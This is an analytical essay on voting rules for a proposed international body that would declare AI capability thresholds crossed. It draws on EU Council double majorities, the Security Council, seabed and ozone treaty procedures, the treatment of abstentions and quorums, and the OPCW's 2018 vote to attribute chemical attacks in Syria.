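The UN Security Council also has two tests, and a single set of weights can express both. That doesn't work for the four-member body. A and C can pass a proposal together, and so can B and D, but A and B cannot, and neither can C and D. If the members had weights and the quota was $q$, it would follow that

$$(w_A + w_C) + (w_B + w_D) \;\geq\; 2q \;>\; (w_A + w_B) + (w_C + w_D).$$

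This is impossible, because both sides add up the same four weights.

The contradiction arises because two winning coalitions can swap members and both become losing. Alan Taylor and William Zwicker proved that a voting rule can be expressed with a set of weights exactly when no such swap is possible among any number of winning coalitions (explained in Kurz and Napel 2015, *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*).

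A voting rule that no single set of weights can represent can still be broken down into several weighted tests, all of which a proposal must pass. The smallest number of tests needed is the rule's dimension. *Weighted Voting, Multicameral Representation, and Power* (Taylor and Zwicker, 1993) studies the US federal legislative system, which has dimension 2.

Kurz and Samaniego (2025), in *Simple games with minimum*, prove that if a proposal needs a fixed number of votes in each chamber, the dimension equals the number of chambers, as long as each chamber requires at least one vote and none requires all of them. If one of two or more chambers requires all its votes, the dimension is one less than the number of chambers. The Security Council needs the votes of all five permanent members and four of the ten elected ones, so with each group counted as a chamber, its dimension is 1.

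In a body with a dimension of 2 or more, no single number correctly represents a government's votes. Two members may even be impossible to rank, if one is stronger on the first test and the other on the second.

### The European Union

The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on laws, has the best-studied double majority. Most proposals need the votes of at least 55% of member states (currently 15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so 24 states can outvote the other three even if the 24 have less than 65% of the population, as the Council's *Qualified majority* illustrates.

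Any 13 states can therefore block a proposal, and so can any four or more with over 35% of the population. No single state has a veto. Germany, France and Italy together have 47% of the population but still need a fourth state to block a proposal, even if it is only Malta, with 0.12%. The treaty text on EUR-Lex sets a stricter test of 72% of the states for proposals that do not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, so eight states can block those.

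Kurz and Napel examined the rule as it applied to the 28 members in 2014, when 16 states had to agree. The states test alone would let 28.6% of all coalitions win. Adding the population test and the four-state rule reduces this to 11.3%.

The four-state rule has almost no effect on these figures, adding ten winning coalitions to the 30,340,708 that pass both of the other tests. But it lets a proposal pass even if it fails the population test. This joins the tests with an "or", which makes the voting system extremely hard to express as weighted tests joined only by "and". The smallest number of such tests needed is the system's dimension. Taylor wrote in 1995 that he knew of no real voting system with a dimension of 3 or more, but Kurz and Napel later proved that the EU's was at least 7.

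To do so, they found seven losing coalitions of which any two could swap members and both become winning. A single weighted test that rejects both coalitions in such a pair must also reject a coalition that should win, so each of the seven needs its own test. *Improved lower bound on the dimension of the EU council's voting rules* (Kober and Weltge, 2020) raised the minimum to 8 by also using groups of three coalitions that no single test can reject together. *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system* (Chen, Cheung and Ng, 2019) cut the upper limit from Kurz and Napel's 13,368 to 24. Nobody has yet found the exact number. If tests can also be combined with "or", three are enough, so negotiators who want an exception like the EU's should write it as an exception rather than try to build it into the weights.

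Kurz and Napel also warn that rounding populations to the nearest thousand changes which coalitions win, and estimates of AI compute are far rougher than census figures.

### Who gains when members join or leave

Under the EU's double majority, small states have much more power than their populations suggest, because every state counts equally in one of the two tests. Kovács and colleagues put Malta's normalised Banzhaf index at 1.74%, about 14 times its share of the population. Germany has 18.8% of the population and an index of 12.2%. On the Shapley–Shubik index, Germany has 18.1% and Malta 0.83%. (These calculations leave out the four-state rule, which hardly affects them.)

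The two indices can rank members differently. If Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia always voted together, they would be the most powerful member on the Banzhaf index, but Germany would be the most powerful on the Shapley–Shubik index. Under a single set of weights, the two indices always rank members in the same order. Here the four countries are stronger on the states test, while Germany is stronger on the population test, with 18.8% of the population to their 14%. The rankings differ because the indices give the two tests different importance.

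Changes in membership can shift voting power in unexpected ways because they affect the state and population tests differently. If six Western Balkan countries joined the EU, its population would grow by only 3.9%, but the number of states needed to pass a proposal would rise from 15 to 19. Kovács and colleagues find that the smallest current members would gain power and the largest would lose it. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia also joined, the population would grow much more, but only one more state would be needed to pass a proposal. Every current member would then have a smaller share of power than today, and Ukraine would rank fifth.

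Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues (2018) found in *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* that Britain's departure reduced the eight smallest states' share of the power, though one might expect all the remaining members to gain when a large one leaves. Because 55% of 28 rounds up to 16 and 55% of 27 rounds up to 15, Brexit made the states test, on which small states are strong, easier to pass. Kirsch and colleagues also repeated the calculation with the requirement held at 16.

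| Normalised Banzhaf index | With Britain, 16 of 28 states | Without Britain, 15 of 27 | Without Britain, 16 of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10.19% | 11.89% | 9.92% |
| Poland | 5.07% | 6.54% | 5.66% |
| Malta | 1.79% | 1.71% | 2.23% |

One state more or less in the requirement decides whether Germany or Malta gains from Brexit. Poland gains either way.

But the normalised index is again misleading for comparing two rules. Kirsch and colleagues give a factor of about 1.05 for converting changes in the normalised index into changes in the absolute one. With that factor, Malta's absolute index rose by about half a percent, and every other remaining member's rose by more.

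A trigger body whose quota was two thirds of its members would have similar jumps. It would need 10 votes with 15 members, 11 with 16, and 12 with 17 or 18. Existing members might then support or oppose a new applicant because of the rounding.

### The environment fund, the ozone treaty and the seabed authority

International organisations have settled disputes between rich and poor countries by requiring proposals to pass two tests. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations*, recommend a method they call "voting by count and account", in which a proposal needs the support of a majority of members and of members who together provide a majority of the contributions. They trace the method to a rabbi, Krochmal of Kremsier, and argue that it is easy to negotiate when an organisation begins and avoids some of the strange results of basic votes,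 which the IMF uses.

The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, works almost this way. The other two bodies in the table use groups of countries. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, divides its parties into developing countries and the rest. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, has a 36-member Council with four chambers under a 1994 agreement. In all three, members vote only if they fail to reach consensus. The last column shows the case where everyone votes yes or no.

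| Body | What a proposal needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Global Environment Facility | 60% of participating countries and 60% of total contributions | More than 40% of the countries, or donors of more than 40% of the money |
| Montreal Protocol, changes to the limits on listed chemicals | Two thirds of the parties, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others | More than a third of all parties, or half of either group |
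| International Seabed Authority, most questions of substance | Two thirds of the Council, with no chamber opposed by a majority of its members | 13 members, or a majority of any chamber |

At the environment fund, developing countries are numerous enough to block a decision together, and donors can do the same through their share of contributions. No single donor has given close to the 40% of total contributions it would need to block a decision alone. The double majority works well there largely because the money comes from many countries.

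In the ozone treaty, the requirement for a majority of developing countries is redundant if everyone votes. Developing countries make up about three quarters of the parties, so half of them are more than a third of the total and can block a change under the two-thirds rule. The requirement for a majority of developed countries does matter, because half of them, about an eighth of all parties, can stop a change that everyone else supports. The parties adopted this arrangement in 1990. The original text required two thirds of the parties and at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the countries that used the most had the most power to resist limits. A similar requirement based on compute would give the countries with the most compute the most power to resist an AI halt.

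Three of the seabed chambers have four members each. They represent the largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the main exporters from mines on land. Developing countries from the rest of the Council form the fourth chamber. Three countries in the same small chamber can therefore block a decision that the other 33 Council members support. Two are not enough, because blocking takes a majority of the chamber.

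The authority reverses the default for mining plans that its expert commission has recommended. Such a plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two members of a four-member chamber can therefore save the plan, and it normally passes if the Council does nothing for 60 days. An AI treaty could protect an expert panel's finding with the same rule.

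Governments negotiated the 1994 agreement partly to meet American objections to the original seabed rules. It offers the United States a guaranteed place in the consumers' chamber, but the United States has never joined. A favourable voting rule isn't always enough to bring a powerful country into a treaty, though it may be necessary.

### Ten members out of 15 and two thirds of the compute

A trigger body could combine the two approaches by requiring that ten of its 15 members support a finding and that these supporters have at least two thirds of the members' total AI compute. Suppose the United States again has 75% of the compute, China has 15%, and the other 13 members have 10% between them.

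The United States is a dictator on the compute test, as it was when votes depended on compute alone. Under the combined rule it has only a veto, because a finding needs its vote and nine others. China does not have a veto, because the other 14 members have 85% of the compute and more than enough votes. In fact China has exactly the same power as the smallest member, and the whole rule is equivalent to

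$$[15;\ 6, \underbrace{1, \dots, 1}_{14}].$$

Raising the compute requirement to 80% would not help China if the 13 small members had equal shares. A finding without China would already need at least nine of them to join the United States. Those nine would have almost 7% of the compute, more than the extra 5% the United States would need to reach 80%. China would gain a veto only if the requirement were above 85%, as with weighted votes.

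The EU solved this by setting a minimum size for a blocking minority. If at least four members had to withhold their votes to block a finding, any 12 members could pass one, whatever their share of the compute. The United States would lose its veto but would need only three partners to block, whereas a group without it would need six members. This rule has three tests, but a single weighted vote gives the same results if the United States has 3 votes, every other member has 1, and a finding needs 12 of the 17. Negotiators who wanted this outcome could write those numbers into the treaty and avoid having to count chips.

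A milder option is the EU's rule for votes in which only some states take part. A blocking minority must have one member more than the smallest number that could reach 35% of the population. In the AI body, the United States could defeat the compute test alone, so under this rule it would need one partner to block a decision.

### A chamber for the United States and China

The second design puts the United States and China in a separate two-member chamber instead of using compute. A finding still needs ten of 15 votes, but it must also clear the chamber. The treaty could require a majority of the chamber to approve the finding, or it could borrow the seabed authority's wording, so that the chamber blocks a finding only if a majority of its members opposes it.

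In a chamber of two countries, a majority means both, so the wording of the rule decides whether each country has a veto. If a majority must approve a finding, both countries have to vote yes, so either can block it. If a majority must not oppose it, the chamber can block the finding only when both vote no.

The table compares both designs with a plain ten-vote rule. The last two columns use the same illustrative probabilities as before, with each member 80% likely to vote yes after a real crossing and 40% likely otherwise.

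| Rule for 15 members | Who has a veto | Power to act | Chance of missing a real crossing | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten votes | Nobody | 15.1% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| Ten votes and two thirds of compute | United States | 10.6% | 23.5% | 2.3% |
| The same, but blocking takes at least four members | Nobody | 10.9% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| Ten votes, and a majority of the US–China chamber approves | United States and China | 7.3% | 37.9% | 1.6% |
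| Ten votes, and a majority of the US–China chamber does not oppose | Nobody | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% |

Adding the four-member minimum to the compute design creates only 106 new winning coalitions out of 32,768 possible ones, so the power to act hardly changes. But in those coalitions nearly everyone except the United States agrees, which is fairly likely when a model has crossed the threshold. The minimum therefore prevents more than a third of the missed crossings and adds very few false findings. It matters even more if the United States votes no regardless of the evidence, because the other 14 members could still pass a finding, as they could under the plain twelve-vote rule.

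The rule that gives both the United States and China a veto can be written as a weighted vote, with 6 votes for each of them, 1 for every other member, and a quota of 20. No set of weights reproduces the rule that gives neither a veto. Under that rule, the United States and nine small members form a winning coalition, as do China and nine small members. Suppose seven of the small members belong to both coalitions. The two coalitions can then swap members so that one consists of the United States, China and the seven shared members, which is one vote short of ten, and the other consists of 11 small members, with both great powers opposed. Both new coalitions lose, but the swap leaves their combined weight unchanged, so in any weighted vote at least one of them would still meet the quota. A treaty meant to produce this result would therefore have to create the separate chamber.

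The United States and China would probably still prefer the version with vetoes. The weaker chamber protects them only when they agree, for example if 13 countries without frontier AI companies wanted to stop both American and Chinese training. It would not protect an American company if China and nine other members voted for a finding against it. Since each country worries mainly about the other, it would most want a veto in this case.

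Adding the European Union to the chamber would remove the difference between the two wordings. A majority of three is two, whether approving or opposing, so blocking a finding would take two of the three. China could then stop a finding against a Chinese company only by winning over the United States, the EU or enough of the other members.

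## Abstention and absence

The voting games described so far let members vote only yes or no, so an abstention counts as a no. Many real bodies count abstentions differently, and this can decide whether a finding passes when governments are unsure of the evidence.

### Three effects of an abstention

An abstention works like a no if the quota is a share of all members. It has no effect if the quota is a share of members "present and voting", meaning those who vote yes or no. It works like consent if a proposal passes unless someone objects. The table applies each rule to two votes in a trigger body of 15.

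| What a finding needs | Effect of an abstention | 9 yes, 4 no, 2 abstain | 5 yes, 0 no, 10 abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all members | Same as a no | Fails, one vote short | Fails |
| Two thirds of those voting yes or no | None | Passes with 9 of 13 | Passes with 5 of 5 |
| No objection | Consent | Fails | Passes |

In the Council of the EU, an abstention usually has the effect of a no vote, but on basic constitutional questions it has the effect of a yes vote, according to *Voting Games with Abstention* (Lindner 2005).

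*Majorities with a quorum* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2010) explains that parliaments may also distinguish between abstaining in the chamber and staying away. Sweden's parliament counts only votes for and against. In Finland's, a proposal needs the votes of more than half the members present, so abstaining counts against it but staying away does not. Some laws in France and Spain need the votes of more than half of all members, so abstaining and staying away both count against them. A treaty that requires "a two-thirds majority" therefore has to specify whether that means two thirds of the votes cast, of the members present, or of all members.

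If only yes and no votes count, a two-thirds rule requires at least twice as many yes votes as no votes. In a 15-member body, six no votes can block a finding when everyone votes yes or no, but four are enough when six members abstain. Abstentions also did not count when the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted in June 2018 on naming those responsible for chemical attacks.

### Voting games with more than two choices

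*Ternary Voting Games* (Machover and Felsenthal, 1997) added abstention to the standard model as a third choice. Let $T(i)$ be 1 if member $i$ votes yes, 0 if it abstains and −1 if it votes no. A ternary voting game gives every list of votes $T$ an outcome $v(T)$, which is 1 if the proposal passes and 0 if it fails. A proposal passes if everyone votes yes and fails if everyone votes no. Changing a vote from no to abstention, or from abstention to yes, never makes a passing proposal fail.

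A member now has a swing when the proposal would pass with its yes and fail with its no. If $\eta_i$ is the number of combinations of the other members' votes in which this happens, the Banzhaf measure is

$$\psi_i = \frac{\eta_i}{3^{\,n-1}}.$$

A member's voting power is the probability that the member can decide the outcome if every other member is equally likely to vote yes, abstain or vote no.

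Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would at first form a council of two, and their votes could combine in nine ways.

| Rule | Combinations that pass | Power to act | Banzhaf measure of each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two yes votes required | Both vote yes | 1 in 9 | 1/3 |
| No objection required | Both vote yes, either one votes yes while the other abstains, or both abstain | 4 in 9 | 2/3 |

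In the yes-or-no model the two rules are identical, and each passes one proposal in four. If each member abstains with probability $t$ and otherwise is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chances of passing are

$$\left(\frac{1-t}{2}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right)^2,$$

and the difference between them is exactly $t$. The wording of a consensus rule therefore matters more the more often governments abstain.

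The draft uses both wordings. A monitored training run needs both countries' approval to start, but an order to pause it stands unless one of them vetoes it. If neither country responds, a new run can't start and a paused run stays paused.

When members can abstain as well as vote yes or no, Coleman's measures may no longer rank them in the same order as the Banzhaf measure. *Probabilistic power indices for games with abstention* (Freixas and Palacios, 2008) gives an example with three members, two of whom have a veto. Both veto holders score 1 on Coleman's power to prevent action, but their Banzhaf measures are 5/9 and 4/9. The stronger one can pass a proposal alone if the others abstain, while the weaker one also needs the third member's vote.

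Josep Freixas and William Zwicker extended the model further in 2003 (Freixas and Lucchetti, 2014, *Power in voting rules with abstention*). In a $(j,k)$ game, members choose among $j$ levels of approval and the vote has $k$ possible outcomes. An ordinary yes-or-no vote is a (2,2) game, and a ternary voting game is a (3,2) game. A trigger body could use a (4,3) game, in which members rate the evidence as strong, moderate, weak or absent, and the result is a halt, another round of tests or no action.

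### Why an abstention is not a veto in the Security Council

A permanent member of the UN Security Council cannot block a resolution by abstaining, although a literal reading of Article 27(3) of the UN Charter would allow it, because the article requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Council has treated abstentions this way since 1946, according to *Voting Power in the UN Security Council* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2014). In 1947 it extended the practice to permanent members who do not take part in a vote, and in 1950 to those who are absent.

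When Britain abstained on a UN Security Council resolution about Indonesia in August 1947, its representative said he did not want the abstention to count as a veto. The Council's Syrian president replied that this was already settled, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security Council in 2022*, a page on a website about the Council's procedure. In 1948, China, France and the United States each let a resolution pass by abstaining.

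Staying away did not block a resolution either. In 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the UN Security Council, the other members agreed to send UN forces to Korea, which the Soviet Union strongly opposed.

UN members have never amended the Charter to match the Security Council's practice of not treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto. The International Court of Justice accepted the practice in a 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, but such opinions are not binding. The founders of a body that declares capability thresholds crossed could avoid this uncertainty by writing the effect of an abstention into its treaty.

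They would also need to do so if they wanted governments to abstain when their own companies' models were under review. Article 27(3) similarly requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully. But if a finding needed ten yes votes out of 15, an American abstention on an American model would have the same effect as a no. And if the treaty required both the United States and China to vote yes, a mandatory American abstention would block the finding.

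### How abstention changes the Council's voting power

In practice, a UN Security Council resolution passes if it has at least nine yes votes and no permanent member votes no. Freixas and Lucchetti express this as a weighted vote with a quota of 9. Every yes adds 1, an abstention adds nothing, and a permanent member's no subtracts 6. Even if the other 14 members all vote yes, one permanent member's no leaves the total at 8.

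Any seven members can still block a resolution by withholding their yes votes. If all five permanent members abstain, two elected members are enough.

In their model of the UN Security Council, Felsenthal and Machover let only the permanent members abstain, because an elected member's abstention has the same effect as a no vote. Freixas and Lucchetti let all 15 members abstain. In both models, each member is equally likely to make any of the choices open to it.

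| | Yes or no only | Permanent members can also abstain | All members can also abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf measure, each permanent member | 0.052 | 0.078 | 0.023 |
| Banzhaf measure, each elected member | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Ratio between them | 10.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Power to act | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.0% |

Elected members matter much more when permanent members can abstain, because a resolution with fewer yes votes from permanent members needs more from elected ones. An elected member could then defeat 30% of the resolutions that pass by changing its vote, compared with 10% in the yes-or-no model.

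Felsenthal and Machover also publish normalised figures, in which allowing abstention lowers a permanent member's share of power from 16.7% to 10.4% and raises an elected member's from 1.65% to 4.8%. These shares suggest that permanent members lose power when they can abstain, but their Banzhaf measure rises. The ratio between the two shares, about 2 to 1, is also too low for this model because it compares raw numbers of swings. A permanent member's swings come from 82,944 combinations of the other members' votes, and an elected member's come from 124,416. Adjusting for this difference gives the ratio of 3.2 in the table.

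Freixas and Lucchetti also split each member's power into two parts, one from choosing between yes and abstention and the other from choosing between abstention and no. An elected member has only the first kind. A permanent member has both, and has more of the first kind than an elected member does (0.0146 against 0.0111), even though each adds one yes vote. This is because a permanent member choosing between yes and abstention faces only four other possible vetoes, while an elected member faces five.

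The power to act is less informative here than the ratios, because whether it rises or falls from the yes-or-no figure depends on who can abstain. If only the permanent members can abstain, it rises, because each is less likely to cast a veto. Letting elected members abstain as well brings it below the yes-or-no figure, because their chance of voting yes falls from a half to a third and nine yes votes become less likely.

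Assuming that members abstain a third of the time is also hard to defend. Machover, in *Response to Braham and Steffen*, concedes that the figure seems unrealistically high. Yes and no votes are symmetric, which justifies giving them equal probabilities, but abstention is not symmetric with either. In the model he was discussing, by Matthew Braham and Frank Steffen, members first decide whether to vote and then how. Equal probabilities at each step would mean abstaining half the time, which Machover finds even less realistic. If the Council's permanent members abstained a tenth of the time and its elected members never did, its power to act would be 3.2%.

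Lindner proves that, under certain conditions and with a quota of half the votes cast, the abstention rate stops affecting the ratio between two members' power as a body grows. This suggests that abstention matters little to relative power in large assemblies, but the result is little help in analysing a council of 15 with vetoes.

### The complaint about missing abstentions

Scholars have often described the Security Council and the US Congress as if abstaining meant voting no. Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *Models and reality*, suggest that this error came from the theory, because someone who has learned to think of votes as yes or no may see only two choices in a rule that has three. Philosophers of science call this theory-laden observation.

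In *Misreporting rules*, Felsenthal and Machover (2001) tested whether voting-power theory had led writers into the mistake by checking introductory textbooks on American government and international relations, whose writers were not working from that theory. The textbooks contained the same mistake, and the test was inconclusive. Felsenthal and Machover did rule out another explanation, that abstentions in the two bodies are too rare and unimportant to mention.

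The yes-or-no model is still common. Rushdi and Rushdi used it for the Security Council in 2023, and Abe's Banzhaf ratio of about 10 to 1 also depends on it. The model is a fair account of the Charter's text and is easier to calculate by hand, but under the assumptions in the table it exaggerates the practical gap between permanent and elected members at least threefold.

### Blocking a vote by staying away

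A quorum is the number of members who must attend for a vote to be valid, and it can make staying away more effective than voting no. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets the quorum at ten of the Executive Council's 15 members. When everyone votes, defeating an ordinary decision takes eight noes, but if six members stay away, the remaining nine cannot decide anything.

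A boycott that fails can backfire, as the table shows for a vote in which only yes and no votes count.

| Supporters and opponents | Everyone attends | Five opponents stay away | Six opponents stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | Passes 8–7 | Passes 8–2 | No quorum |
| 7 and 8 | Fails 7–8 | Passes 7–3 | No quorum |

In the second row, the opponents would have blocked the proposal if they had all attended. If only one of the six planned absentees attends, however, the council has its quorum and the proposal passes. Opponents therefore need to be sure that the others will stay away before they try a boycott.

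The draft treaty counts only members "present and voting" when the council decides on changes to the compute thresholds. For most other decisions it requires "a majority" without specifying of whom. If that means a majority of all 15 members, a proposal needs eight votes in favor no matter how many members are absent or abstain. Opponents who boycott the meeting but fail to stop the vote would then do their side no harm, because being absent has the same effect as voting no.

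The quorum also affects emergency changes. The agency's head can tighten the compute thresholds immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Six governments could therefore end the change by staying away from the council for those 30 days. If the change instead lasted until the council repealed it, a boycott would keep it in force.

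Until 1890 the US House of Representatives had a quorum that was even easier to break, because it counted only yes and no votes. Members could sit in the chamber and deny the House a quorum by declining to vote. Speaker Thomas Reed ended this by counting every member present, whether or not they voted.

Laruelle and Valenciano discuss an alternative, the approval quorum, which requires a minimum number of yes votes instead of a minimum attendance, so opponents gain nothing by staying home. Referendums in Germany and Hungary use one. The Security Council's nine-vote requirement works the same way, so a boycott can block a decision only if at least seven members join it or a permanent member stays to vote no.

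They also describe a rule they had not found in use anywhere, a majority of non-abstaining members. A proposal passes if its supporters outnumber its opponents and the absentees combined, and abstentions do not count. This would suit a trigger body well, since a government with honest doubts could abstain without hurting the proposal, but an absence would count as a no vote. The rule alone would let one government make a finding if all the others abstained, so it would also need a minimum number of yes votes.

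### When a doubtful government would abstain

A government that doubts a finding has little reason to vote no if abstaining blocks the finding just as well. Abstaining offends the finding's supporters less and may leave more room to change position later. World Politics Review's *When It Comes to U.N. Diplomacy, Not All Abstentions Are Equal* notes that diplomats often abstain to send a subtle signal about their interests and priorities. Delegates can also avoid a politically sensitive vote by hurrying to the toilet so that the record shows them as absent, according to Global Issues' *Where do UN Diplomats Hide During Politically-Sensitive Voting?* (2021).

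A quota that requires a fixed number of yes votes works badly when many members are unsure. If abstentions do not count, a government that cannot interpret the test results can leave the decision to those that can. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold, five of 15 members abstain for this reason, and the other ten each have an 80% chance of voting yes. If the quota is two thirds of the votes cast, seven yes votes are enough and the finding passes 88% of the time. If the quota is two thirds of all members, all ten must vote yes, which happens only 11% of the time.

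A permanent member of the Security Council that votes no takes sole responsibility for blocking the finding, while one that abstains leaves the result to others. The table uses the same illustrative chances of a yes vote as before, 80% if the threshold has really been crossed and 40% if it has not. In the table, elected members who do not vote yes are assumed to vote no.

| Permanent members who do not vote yes | Chance of missing a real crossing | Chance of a false finding |
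|---|---|---|
| Always vote no | 67.3% | 0.6% |
| Are equally likely to vote no or abstain | 41.4% | 3.3% |
| Always abstain | 1.8% | 9.5% |

A council with vetoes could declare most real crossings if permanent members with doubts abstained instead of vetoing. They would be most likely to abstain when the halt would do them little harm or when they did not want the blame for blocking it. Abstaining would also suit a government that believed the evidence but did not want to vote against its own company. A government whose main fear was the halt itself would still use its veto.

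The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whom Machover quotes, thought that members should have to attend and vote but be free to declare themselves neutral. A public abstention exposes a member to criticism if the answer was obvious, while an absent member can make excuses. Bentham also thought that many neutral votes in a doubtful case would show that the assembly had not deliberated enough.

A trigger body could treat abstentions as a sign of doubt about the evidence and order new tests whenever, say, five or more members abstained. Governments that wanted to delay a halt would then have a reason to abstain even if the evidence had convinced them, and it would be hard to prove that they were feigning doubt.

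## The 2018 vote that let the chemical weapons body name attackers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty with 193 member states. In June 2018 its members voted to have it identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Seven months earlier, Russia had vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation with the same task, which ended it. The investigation's supporters could not overcome that veto in the Security Council, so they turned to the OPCW, where Russia had one vote among many and abstentions did not count.

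### Russia's vetoes

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a suspected sarin attack outside Damascus killed more than 1,000 people (The National, *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). More attacks followed. An OPCW fact-finding mission could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no mandate to identify the attacker. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the attackers.

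The investigators held Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They blamed Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, had initially supported the investigation but now rejected its findings and wanted substantial changes to how it worked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*.

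The mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017. On 24 October an American draft to extend it for a year failed in the Council. UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel* reported that 11 members voted yes, Russia and Bolivia voted no, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. On 16 November a second American draft failed with 11 votes for and two against, while China and Egypt abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions*. A rival text, which Russia had submitted and withdrawn before Bolivia took it up, got only four votes. The next day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension, according to UN News' *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons* (2017), and the investigation ended.

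Both American drafts won eleven votes, two more than the Council needs, so Russia's veto alone defeated them. Without a veto, they would have passed under a ten-vote rule but fallen one vote short under a twelve-vote rule. They would also have passed under the reform that Gould and Rablen tested, which requires two permanent members for a veto, because China abstained both times.

The expiry date mattered as much as the veto, because the mandate lapsed unless the Council renewed it, and Russia could close the investigation by blocking renewal. If the mandate had been open-ended, Russia would have needed nine votes to end it, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed the attempt. But Russia might never have agreed in 2015 to an investigation that it could not stop.

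### Two voting rules in one organisation

The OPCW makes decisions through the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, and a smaller Executive Council. The table gives their rules under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| | Conference | Executive Council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | All 193 | 41, elected for two years |
| Votes needed on matters of substance | Two thirds of the yes and no votes, if consensus fails | Two thirds of all members, so 28 |
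| Effect of an abstention | None | Same as a no |
| What it takes to block | More than half as many noes as yeses | 14 members who do not vote yes |

When consensus fails in the Conference, the chair must postpone the vote for 24 hours and seek agreement in the meantime. Procedural questions need only a simple majority. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural, they treat it as substantive unless two thirds of those voting decide otherwise. In the Security Council, a single permanent member can use its veto to have a disputed question treated as substantive.

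The 41 seats on the Executive Council are divided among regional groups. As a rule, 16 of them go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, but these countries get no extra votes. A trigger body could similarly reserve seats for the countries with the most compute while giving every seat one vote.

The Convention reverses the default for challenge inspections, which a member can demand if it suspects another of cheating. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 members, vote to stop it (OPCW, *Executive Council*). Any 11 members can therefore keep it going.

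Any member can call a special session of the Conference if a third of the members support the request, which at the time meant 64. Eleven governments, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, requested one on 30 May 2018, and more than 64 members backed it. China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela questioned the eleven governments' motives but could not prevent the meeting.

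### The vote of 27 June 2018

Britain proposed the decision, with the support of 30 other countries. Opponents offered five amendments, none of which got more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their draft in favour of one from Burundi, which dropped it after the British text passed.

The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists 82 states that voted for the British text and 24 that voted against, but does not give the number of abstentions. McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, gives the usual figure of 26, while The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* (2021) counts 27. The difference may be due to Bahrain, which The Trench treats as an abstainer but the official record lists as voting yes. The table uses 26.

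| Whose votes count | Share in favour | Yes votes needed for two thirds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those voting yes or no (the actual rule) | 82 of 106 (77%) | 71 | Passes with 11 to spare |
| Those voting yes, no or abstaining | 82 of 132 (62%) | 88 | Fails by 6 |
| All states at the session | 82 of 152 (54%) | 102 | Fails by 20 |
| All members of the OPCW | 82 of 193 (42%) | 129 | Fails by 47 |

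The decision therefore passed comfortably under the Conference's rule but would have failed under every other rule in the table. With 27 abstentions, the shortfall in the second row would have been seven votes instead of six.

The decision passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. Opponents needed 42 noes to block it, which they could have reached by winning over 18 of the abstainers. Later votes suggest that they would not have won that many. When the Conference voted on punishing Syria in 2021, six of the 2018 abstainers (Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay) voted in favour, and only one, Pakistan, voted against. Losing supporters was a more likely threat, since the decision would also have failed if 12 of the 82 had voted no.

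In 2018 the OPCW's members adopted *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, which requires the organisation's staff, the Technical Secretariat, to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. It covers attacks that the fact-finding mission had confirmed or thought likely, except those on which the UN investigation had already reported. Outside Syria, the OPCW can help identify attackers only if the state where the attack happened asks it to. The mandate has no expiry date, so Russia could not end it by blocking a renewal, as it had in the UN Security Council.

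### Whether the Conference had the power

Opponents argued that the decision was unlawful. Russia said that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against a state, and that attribution is an important part of that power. Iran objected that the Convention gives neither the Director-General nor the Secretariat the right to name an attacker. Several governments thought that members would first have to amend the Convention.

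If the change amounted to an amendment, as its opponents argued, a single vote against would have defeated it under Article XV of the Convention. The dispute over legality was therefore also about whether Russia or Syria could block the change alone.

The decision's supporters relied on Article VIII, under which the Conference may take decisions on "any questions, matters or issues" related to the Convention and must review whether members comply. The article also requires the Secretariat to carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it. These provisions answer Russia's argument fairly well, because collecting evidence and reporting on it does not coerce anyone. Iran's objection is harder to dismiss, since the Conference can delegate only powers that it has, and the Convention does not mention attribution. But the Conference could hardly review whether members comply with a ban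 on chemical weapons if it could never ask who had used them.

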